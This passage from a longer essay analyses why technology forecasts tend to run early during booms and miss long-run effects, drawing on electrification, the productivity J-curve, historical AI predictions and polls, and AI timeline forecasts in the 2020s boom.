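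Three cases can suggest these explanations but can't prove them. All three are here because their forecasts were badly wrong, and people remember the forecast of 900,000 phones because the figure is absurd. Roughly correct forecasts rarely become anecdotes. Driverless cars also combined eager promoters, no cost trend and a demanding safety standard, so it's impossible to tell from this case alone which of the three caused the delay. To separate the effects of these features, a researcher would have to choose a few dozen technologies by a fixed rule, record the features from documents written at the time of each forecast, and only then look up what happened.

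## Why boom-time forecasts run early and long-run effects are missed

Sociologists and economists have proposed general explanations for errors in technology forecasts. These explanations are useful only if they make testable predictions, such as which forecasters will be too early. A cause that is equally strong in booms and quiet years can't explain why forecasts would be worse during booms.

### Promises that turn into targets

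Engineers usually need money long before they have anything to sell, so they have to tell funders what they will build and when. These early forecasts are partly bids for funds. The sociology of expectations studies how such promises affect a technology. According to *A Sociology of Expectations*, promises matter especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful but it still needs investors' money.

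Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises become requirements. One of Van Lente's cases is the race to develop high-definition television, which began with a general promise of a better picture. Funders and companies that accept such a promise turn it into specifications and milestones and judge the engineers by these. If the engineers fall short, the people involved strengthen, weaken or withdraw the promise, and the cycle begins again. The National Science Foundation's trillion-dollar estimate for nanotechnology likewise became a target.

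Competition for funds should make forecast dates too early, because an applicant who promises results in five years will often beat an equally able one who promises them in ten. But people work hard to meet a target, which can make a forecast come true. Chipmakers planned for decades around Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which surely helped to keep it true. Promised dates should therefore be too early mainly when extra money and effort can't produce the result on time, as seems to have happened with driverless cars.

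One way to test whether the need for funding distorts forecasts is to ask engineers anonymously when they expect a technology to arrive, then compare their answers with the dates in their funding proposals. If the anonymous dates are later, the need for funds is probably distorting the public forecast. If both dates are equally early, the engineers believe what they are promising and the error has another cause.

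### Large numbers and confident voices

Research firms sell forecasts and founders sell shares, so both have reasons to prefer large forecasts. *The business of expectations* calls firms that sell forecasts "promissory organizations" and finds that their influence is highly uneven, so a large forecast doesn't guarantee an audience. Proving directly that larger forecasts sell more reports would require sales records, which research firms have little reason to publish.

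The internet forecasts do not fit this explanation well. Jupiter had the same commercial motive in 1995, when it underestimated online shopping, and in 2003, when it was nearly right. The motive can explain the exaggeration of 1999 only if something restrained it in the other years. By 2003 customers could compare forecasts with several years of sales, which may have discouraged exaggeration. In 1995 the firms had almost no data, but investors were not yet paying extraordinary prices for internet shares. If this is right, sellers' forecasts should exceed those of disinterested people most when a market is both fashionable and hard to measure.

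Boom-time forecasts can also look too early even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased, because reporters may quote only the shortest forecasts. Suppose that ten people expect a technology in 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, and that it takes 27.5 years, the average of their forecasts. If reporters quote only the three shortest, the forecasts readers see average 10 years, which gives a delay ratio of 2.75.

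Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, describes how promises about nanotechnology and AI circulated on a massive scale in the media, and asks why pessimistic stories of disruption did so well. Alarming forecasts can evidently attract as much attention as hopeful ones, so this kind of selection may favour early dates in both. It can also keep a false but exciting figure circulating, such as the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. A boom probably strengthens the effect because more people make forecasts and more reporters want someone to quote. A researcher could check this by comparing the forecasts that newspapers quote with the full results of a survey from the same year.

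### What designers overlook

The economist Shane Greenstein, who wrote a Digitopoly column on Amara's law, argues that forecasts run early because designers in the laboratory can't see the obstacles to adoption. Everyone in a start-up works on the same well-defined problem, but the customer is usually an organisation whose departments have different budgets and priorities. A new product has to get through procurement, work with existing systems, and win over staff who need training and like their current routines. It may also need laws and licences that don't exist yet.

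Even small obstacles like these can together cause a long delay. If four departments must each approve a purchase, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so within a year, the chance that all four approve it in that time is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A designer who asks only one department will hear that the purchase is likely, when it probably won't be approved within the year.

Most of Greenstein's examples are of companies that learned about their customers in time. VideaHealth makes software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients who were reluctant to have a filling, persuaded them to buy it. The designers of Encarta, an encyclopedia sold on disc, found that parents would spend no more than three minutes with it in a shop, so they designed its pictures and sounds to impress them in that time. These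 examples show that designers misjudge demand, but not how many years off this makes their forecasts.

Wise found that people predicted technologies better than their effects, as one would expect if forecasters understand machines better than they understand customers. But overlooked obstacles to adoption can't explain forecasts that were wrong about what the technology could do. Most of the companies that missed their dates for driverless taxis never had a car that could do the job, so procurement and training had little to do with the delay.

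Friction can cause failure as well as delay, so Greenstein is too generous in describing its result only as delay. The shipping platform TradeLens worked, but it never overcame the friction.

### From electric motors to productive factories

The best-documented delay is between electric power and gains in factory productivity. The economic historian Paul David used this delay in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) to explain why computers had so far done little for the economy. The Nobel-winning economist Robert Solow had complained in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

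In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the whole network ran all day, however few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

The first electric motors changed almost none of this. When a Columbia University professor visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, its motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers later moved to *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines, and finally to *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor. Only unit drive let them arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also use lighter, single-storey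 buildings, because the structure no longer had to support the shafts.

The table combines Devine's productivity figures for American manufacturing with electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery. The shares come from David and from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

| Year | Electric share of power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
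|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity surged only almost forty years later. *Total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital together, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

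David and Wright attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked. Replacing them was not profitable until electricity became cheap in the 1910s and investment picked up in the 1920s. If this explanation is right, a technology that requires new premises or procedures should produce its first large gains in new firms, and the gains should spread as old equipment wears out.

David also points out that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed 50% adoption. For example, suppose a new method halves costs and spreads along a logistic curve. Adoption rises fastest at 50%, but average costs are still falling, so each further saving is a larger proportion of the remaining cost. Productivity growth therefore peaks at about 59% adoption, where *s*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *s*/2) is highest, with *s* as the share of production that uses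 the new method. A forecaster who expects the largest gains while the technology is still new will be too early, even if the technology performs as promised.

Higher wages also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than ten years earlier, which gave factory owners a strong reason to get more out of each worker. The process can take less than forty years. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But its manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, so adopting the technology quickly did not bring the same gains.

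David warned against using electricity's dates to predict the future of computers. He estimated that by the late 1980s computers had spread through the American economy about as far as electricity had spread through its factories at the start of the twentieth century, but he thought such resemblances were probably coincidences. His caution was wise, because American productivity growth picked up from the mid-1990s but slowed again about a decade later.

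David calls the forecasters' mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. They see a bright future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead, and when those obstacles appear, other people dismiss the technology altogether. Of the accounts here, this one comes closest to explaining both halves of Amara's law with a single error. In a boom, the sign of this error would be forecasts that describe the finished system in detail, with almost no detail on the steps needed to reach it.

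### The productivity J-curve

A technology can also seem to have less effect than it does because statisticians miss part of what its users produce. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that technologies such as computers and AI need large investments in training, new procedures and other things that national accounts measure poorly. Measured productivity growth is too low while firms make these investments and too high when the investments start to raise output. On a graph, this dip and later rise form a J shape.

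Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. It moves some of them to reorganising the business around a new technology. Each worker who spends a year reorganising produces one unit of know-how, which adds 0.3 units of goods in every later year. In year 3, 95 workers are making goods and the firm already has 20 units of know-how, so it makes 95 + 0.3 × 20 = 101 units. The last column shows what happens if the know-how turns out to be useless.

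| Year | Workers reorganising | Know-how at start of year | Goods made | Goods made if know-how is useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 93 | 90 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 101 | 95 |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 107.5 | 100 |

Official statistics count the goods and all 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1. By year 4 it is 19% above that low point. A full account would add the 10 units of know-how to the firm's output in year 1, bringing the total to 100, so productivity would not fall. In year 4 it would count the know-how as an input that contributes 7.5 units of goods, and productivity would again be unchanged. The investment is a good one, since by the end of year 6 the firm has recovered the 25 units of goods it gave up, but measured productivity falls and then rises only because the statistics leave out the know-how.

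Under the J-curve, therefore, a forecaster who relies on the figures for year 1 will expect too little economic effect, and one who extrapolates from the rise between years 2 and 4 will expect too much. The curve doesn't show whether forecasts of capability are too early.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once hidden investment in computer hardware and software is included. They partly use share prices to value assets that are missing from company accounts. This is reasonable over a long period but risky in a boom, when investors may be paying for know-how that will prove worthless.

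Real disruption can also cause productivity to dip. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys to follow American manufacturers that adopted AI for tasks such as prediction. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity at first. A method meant to isolate cause and effect put the loss at about 44%, but only for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. The factories also held more half-finished goods and cut jobs, so measurement alone does not explain the losses. About half of the loss at older factories was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well.

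Early adopters later grew faster on average, especially the younger ones. This fits David and Wright's explanation, since young firms have fewer old routines to replace. But the result covers only businesses that survived the dip, and the data don't show when the gains began to exceed the losses.

### Why people expect too little in the long run

The simplest reason for long-run underestimates is that steady percentage improvement compounds, so forecasts that assume equal yearly steps fall further and further behind. Solar power is the clearest case. Sometimes the rate of improvement also rises. David reports that the real price of electricity in the United States fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Anyone who extended the first trend from 1902 to 1920 would have expected the price to fall by about a fifth, but it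 fell by nearly four-fifths.

Forecasters can also overestimate growth by assuming it will keep compounding, as people did when they extrapolated the internet traffic growth of the 1990s. They therefore need to know whether a trend has already lasted through several changes in the underlying technology, as the fall in solar prices had by 2009.

Forecasters may also miss a technology's most valuable uses. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell told an audience in Philadelphia that electricity was an "enormously powerful and convenient means of transferring power from one point to another". Devine shows that this view was common. Engineers compared the costs of using steam and electricity to turn the shafts that drove factory machines, but the larger gains later came from getting rid of the shafts. Even a careful calculation of energy savings would have missed most of the benefit.

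To check for unforeseen uses, a researcher could list the uses people forecast early in a boom and, five years later, measure the share of spending on uses not listed. A large share would suggest that the early forecasts missed something important, and a small one would count against the excuse that the best uses are always still to come.

The economist Carlota Perez gives another reason to expect more from a technology after a crash. In Perez's theory, each technological revolution begins with an *installation period*, in which speculators finance new infrastructure until prices collapse. A recession follows, and then a *deployment period*, in which the technology spreads through the whole economy. Perez's 2002 book, quoted by Stratechery, calls the financial frenzy a "powerful force" in spreading a revolution's infrastructure. Investors who lose their money have in effect paid for infrastructure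 that later users get cheaply.

Railways fit this theory well, and fibre-optic cable less well if Odlyzko is right that much of it was never used. The theory works best for things that last and have more than one use. Empty conduits were still useful years later, whereas the specialised computers used to mine bitcoin soon became obsolete and could do little else. The theory is mainly a reason not to be too gloomy after a crash, because forecasters in the middle of a boom can already see the infrastructure going up and are more likely to exaggerate its value than to overlook it.

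Perez's theory doesn't date the recovery, because the length of the recession depends on what governments do. It also rests on only five cases, the revolutions Perez counts since the 1770s. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) surveys the different lists drawn up by other scholars. David and Wright had a similar worry about the long lists of "general purpose technologies", those that transform many industries at once. They doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

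### Explanations built from successes

Electricity, railways, computers and the internet all succeeded in the end. Historians who study only such cases will always find that the disappointment was temporary, because they have left out the technologies that never recovered. The Economist estimates that four in ten technologies recover from the trough, so an investor who backed ten could expect six to fail.

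Failed technologies also face procurement rules, old equipment and expensive reorganisation, so these obstacles can't be signs of eventual success. In the J-curve example, the firm makes 90 units of goods in year 1 whether its know-how is valuable or useless, and its managers could blame "adjustment costs" in both cases. The difference appears only in year 2, when valuable know-how begins to add to output. Anyone who treats the dip as evidence of a coming rise would keep paying for useless know-how.

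David accepts much of this. He wrote that productivity gains are "neither assured" nor safe from the cost of exploring blind alleys, and that no market mechanism guarantees them. His account explains why a valuable technology may take decades to show its value, but not how to tell whether a disappointing technology is valuable. That needs other evidence, such as results from the few users who have already reorganised around it.

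The objection is weaker against the causes of forecasts that run early. Fundraising, selective quotation and overlooked friction should affect failed technologies as much as successful ones, and researchers can look for them in nanotechnology or blockchain as easily as in railways. The case for these causes is therefore stronger than the case for the causes of long-run underestimates, although nobody has yet measured how many years each one typically contributes to a forecast's error.

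### Causes to check for in a boom

All of these checks can be made without knowing how a technology will turn out, though some need a few years of data.

| Cause | Likely error | Present in a boom if |
|---|---|---|
| Promises become targets | Dates too early | Engineers give later dates in anonymous surveys than in funding proposals |
| Sellers gain from large numbers | Forecasts too high | Sellers forecast more than disinterested groups do for the same quantity and year |
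| Early dates get the attention | Well-known dates too early | Forecasts quoted in the press are earlier than the average in a full survey |
| Designers overlook friction | Adoption dates too early | Designers expect wide use sooner than customers' own purchasing and training staff do |
| Old equipment and routines remain | Economic effects expected too early | Most users have added the technology to existing processes without redesigning them |
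| Statistics miss investment | Economic effects look too small, then too large | Users spend heavily on training and reorganisation while their measured productivity stalls or falls |
| Improvement compounds | Long-run forecasts too low | Cost or performance has improved by a steady percentage for at least ten years, and forecasts assume much less |
| Nobody foresees important uses | Long-run forecasts too low | A large share of spending goes to uses missing from forecasts made five years earlier |
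| A crash leaves useful infrastructure | Forecasts after the crash too low | Most of the boom's investment goes into assets that will last ten years and can serve other purposes |

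## AI forecasts in the booms and slumps before 2012

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, through two booms and the slumps that followed. If the boom claim is right, forecasts made during the booms should have put human-level AI fewer years away. The evidence for testing this is thin because few people published dates, the first known poll took place in 1972 and the next in 2005, and historians disagree about which years were slumps.

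### Two booms and at least one slump

The first boom followed a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. Most of the money came from ARPA, a US Department of Defense agency created in 1958. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Then funders lost patience. The US government stopped paying for research on machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's research council against ambitious AI work. ARPA cut some contracts from two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more.

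The whole field may not have slumped. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. In a review of old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the AI scientist Nils Nilsson, who described the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes". Historians could therefore disagree about whether a forecast from 1976 was made in a slump or a boom.

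The second boom was in *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists such as doctors and engineers. Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar military programme. By 1985 investment in AI was about $1 billion a year, according to Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*. But expert systems were expensive to keep up to date. The computer maker DEC, whose system was the standard success story, had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and equipment in 1989, and few other companies could afford that. Accounts agree that a slump began in the late 1980s, but Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, while *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, says it lasted two decades.

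### Forecasts from the 1960s boom

In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which gives a signed timing error of +30 years and a delay ratio of 4. Simon and Newell made this forecast before ARPA existed. Garvey argues that such promises helped to attract ARPA's money, in which case the optimism partly caused the boom.

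Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do. This is usually read as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser doubts that reading because Simon also expected people to keep many kinds of job. But Simon expected this because people would still be relatively cheap at those jobs, not because machines would be unable to do them, so the usual reading seems fair.

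The mathematician I. J. Good is more useful for this test because he gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed any human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years. His horizon had grown from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970. Good seems to have become more cautious as the boom faded, although he wasn't describing quite the same machine each time.

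In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, the most extreme forecast of the period. The quotation is probably not genuine. Minsky denied having said it, and the article got much else wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

Muehlhauser found that this optimism came from a few prominent scientists, while most early AI papers included no predicted dates. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. People rarely quote this remark today, probably because it turned out to be sensible.

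### Forecasts from the 1980s boom

The Fifth Generation project was to run for ten years in three phases, at a cost of about $500 million. Its goal was to produce computers for the Japanese society of the 1990s, including ones that people could address in ordinary language. It produced working parallel computers but no system that could hold a general conversation. If ChatGPT counts as the first product to do that for ordinary users, the goal was met about thirty years late, with a delay ratio of about 4.

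The American programme also ran for a decade, and one of its main aims was a self-driving military vehicle. The agency gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, less than halfway through the programme. Doug Lenat, who led a project called Cyc, forecast an amount of work instead of a date. He thought encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules and has not fulfilled that vision.

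At a conference panel in 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case for five years ahead, in which the big programmes failed, companies lost interest and money for AI disappeared. Much of this was happening by the end of the decade. McDermott meant it as a warning, not a forecast, but it was one of the best guesses of the boom. It also shows that not everyone shared the boom's optimism, since the researchers who had lived through the 1960s were urging restraint.

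None of these forecasts were about human-level AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. The search that produced the best-known collection of AI predictions found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power, which had little to do with expert systems. A boom may therefore raise expectations for the product being sold without leading people to predict human-level AI any sooner.

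### The poll of 1972

In 1973 Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh AI laboratory that Lighthill criticised, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It asked how many years computers would take to show adult human intelligence. One chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50, and 25 chose more than 50. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, print these as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people.

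The median answer was 50 years, but this figure is rough because the survey offered no option between 20 and 50. If the 19 people who chose 50 actually expected dates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years away, the median would be about 40 years. Either way, Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, is right that these researchers don't look more optimistic than those in later surveys, whose medians were mostly 30 to 40 years away.

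The poll can't show how AI researchers felt at the height of the boom. By 1972 machine translation had already failed publicly and ARPA was cutting its grants, so some respondents may have been more hopeful ten years earlier. But more than two-thirds of the respondents chose something longer than twenty years, which refutes the common story that AI researchers have always said "twenty years".

### Predictions that stayed about twenty years away

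In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their own expected death, which counts against the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

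This cluster is fairly loose, since about two-thirds of the experts chose something outside it. Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had similar time horizons to the rest, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, found a flaw in this inference. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person forecasts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2011, three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast have failed. These six average 16.7 years, while all nine average 20, even though forecasters chose the same horizons each time. Failed forecasts should therefore have a shorter average horizon than the rest. If the averages are the same, later forecasters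 must have been choosing shorter horizons than earlier ones, or the sample is too small to tell.

### Did the dates move with the mood?

AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person from the collection, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the median year by which each type of forecaster thought AI was more likely than not to exist. The number of predictions is in brackets, and "AGI researchers" are people working directly on machines with general intelligence.

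| Type of forecaster | Made before 2000 | Made since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 (13) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |
| All | 2024 (18) | 2042 (41) |

Since 2000, AGI researchers have expected AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers, so any comparison between periods depends heavily on who made the forecasts in each. Comparing periods largely means comparing three groups, which Muehlhauser found had made about 70% of the forecasts in the collection: the founders of the field, a circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

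Predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years ahead. For any given number of years, the share of forecasters who expected AI within that time differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points. With 18 predictions in one group and 41 in the other, the gap would have to reach about 38 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so the test could miss quite a large difference. Dividing the predictions at 2000 also does not separate boom from slump well, because the earlier period contains both booms and a good part of the slump.

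The best evidence for a boom effect is six predictions from before 1980, all with horizons shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. That would normally count as statistically significant, but the calculation treats the six as independent, and the founders of AI knew one another and shared many assumptions. If the six represent only three separate opinions, the probability is 12.5%. AI Impacts may also have chosen 1980 as the cut-off after noticing that the earliest predictions were short.

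Even if the difference is real, it may not hold for the field as a whole. On the even-spread assumption, about 39% of the people in Michie's poll expected AI within 30 years. The chance that six people drawn at random from such a group would all expect it that soon is less than 0.5%. So either the famous forecasters were unusually hopeful, as Muehlhauser thinks, or researchers in general had become more cautious by 1972, or both.

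Almost no AI forecasts from the 1980s are available to test. Five of the six early predictions seem to date from before 1971, and only about two seem to come from the expert systems boom. Nobody is known to have polled researchers during that boom.

Polls from the later slump give contradictory answers, as this table shows. (The 2011 median is for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the 2009 one for passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.)

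| Poll | Mood | Answers | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | End of the first boom | 62 | 50 years (perhaps 40) |
| Dartmouth anniversary conference, 2006 | Slump | 123 | More than 50 years |
| AGI conference, 2009 | Slump | 21 | 31 years |
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | Slump | 35 | 39 years |

In 1972, 60% of respondents expected human-level AI within 50 years, compared with 19% in 2006, when another 41% said never. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it fits the claim that forecasts are more optimistic during booms. But the 2006 question was stricter, since it was about when machines would simulate "every other aspect" of human intelligence. In the 2009 and 2011 polls, also taken during the slump, the expected wait was no longer than in 1972, but the respondents had chosen to attend conferences on advanced AI and were probably keener than most. Researchers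 in the slump were therefore either much gloomier than in 1972 or slightly more hopeful, depending on the poll.

### How a constant horizon differs from a boom effect

If booms affected forecasts, horizons would shorten when funding rose and lengthen when it fell. With a constant horizon, the predicted date would move one year later each year. Apart from Good's change of mind and the six early predictions, the record before 2012 fits a roughly constant horizon at least as well as a boom effect, though that horizon is better described as twenty to fifty years, depending on the forecaster, than as always twenty.

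A forecast that always puts human-level AI 20 years away isn't necessarily irrational. If the chance of it arriving is 3.4% in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, the median arrival date is always 20 years away, because 0.966²⁰ is about one half. Someone who believed this in 1960 would have put the chance of no such AI by 2010 at 18%, so its absence would not have been astonishing. A sensible forecaster would still have lowered the yearly chance somewhat as the decades passed, unless progress gave a reason not to.

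The two errors also call for different corrections. If booms shorten horizons, dates forecast during booms should be moved later and those forecast during slumps earlier. If people instead always say "twenty years" and human-level AI arrives in 2040, the forecast from 1960 is 60 years too early, the one from 2020 is exactly right, and the one from 2030 is ten years too late. That habit is a reason to give forecasters' dates little weight, but not to move them in either direction. The habit may not have lasted, however. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median forecast in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year.

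## How AI timelines have moved during the 2020s boom

Before 2012, too few people published AI timelines for anyone to tell how a boom affected those forecasts. In the 2020s, some forecasters have revised their dates every few months, so we can compare the revisions with investment and with each new generation of models.

### Signs of a boom

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. The International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion of investment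 related to data centres by 2030, according to a November 2026 report by Asianet Newsable.

Use is growing quickly too. The combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose almost fivefold during 2025, to $30 billion, according to the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at a quarter, based on Census Bureau figures. In mid-2024 it was 5.1%, though that figure covered only use in producing goods and services. Still, investors are paying for far more use than there is, since the $4 trillion is more than a hundred times the three companies' yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025.

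The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected public attention to AI to rise steeply, but its chosen survey measure showed no increase by August 2026. The group suspects that it chose a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a convenient starting point for the boom.

### What researchers, panels and lab leaders expect

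*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, offers the best comparison of forecasts made before and during the boom. They asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, mid-2022 and October 2023. The table shows their results beside newer forecasts about other milestones. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

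| Forecasters | Made | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI researchers | Mid-2022 | Same | 2060 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 |
| AI researchers | Mid-2022 | Same | 2164 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Same | 2116 |
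| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | December 2026 | One system passes four kinds of test, including robotics | April 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | AGI | 2028–2030 (a range, not a median) |
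| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Early 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a data centre" | 2027–2028 (a range, not a median) |

The date by which the researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier in the six years before the boom and 13 years earlier in the boom's first year. This fits the boom claim, but AI had also improved a great deal by October 2023, and the surveys can't separate the two causes. The dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved only one year earlier on average, which suggests that the same news had much more effect on forecasts of a distant, loosely imagined event than on forecasts of events the respondents could picture. Excitement might explain this, but so might a reasonable belief that progress will speed up.

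The forecast dates are less reliable than the changes in them. In 2023, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task put that date 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability by fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The wording of the question changed the forecast more than the first year of the boom did. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even stranger, because an occupation is made up of tasks.

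The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert put the chance of the milestone before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does happen this century, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when this conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057.

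The 2050 forecast is conditional and should be quoted with its condition. The milestone also has requirements that have little to do with raw ability. The system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and convince most of a panel.

The institute ran a similar exercise in 2022, just before the boom. Experts then put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 45.5% and superforecasters put it at 21%, according to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The 2026 figures imply about 40% by 2050 for experts and 40% by 2047 for superforecasters. It is doubtful that the two exercises are comparable, because both the people and the definitions changed. If they are, the superforecasters' probability roughly doubled over nearly four years of the boom, while the experts' stayed about the same.

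The heads of the leading labs expect AGI much sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher made that forecast precise enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance.

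Different definitions explain some of the twenty-year gap between the lab leaders and the panel, but the gap is far larger than any revision either group has made during the boom. But even the well-known sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who used to say that AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, now say it is about ten years away, according to an article by Helen Toner, as described by 80,000 Hours.

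### Revisions since the start of 2025

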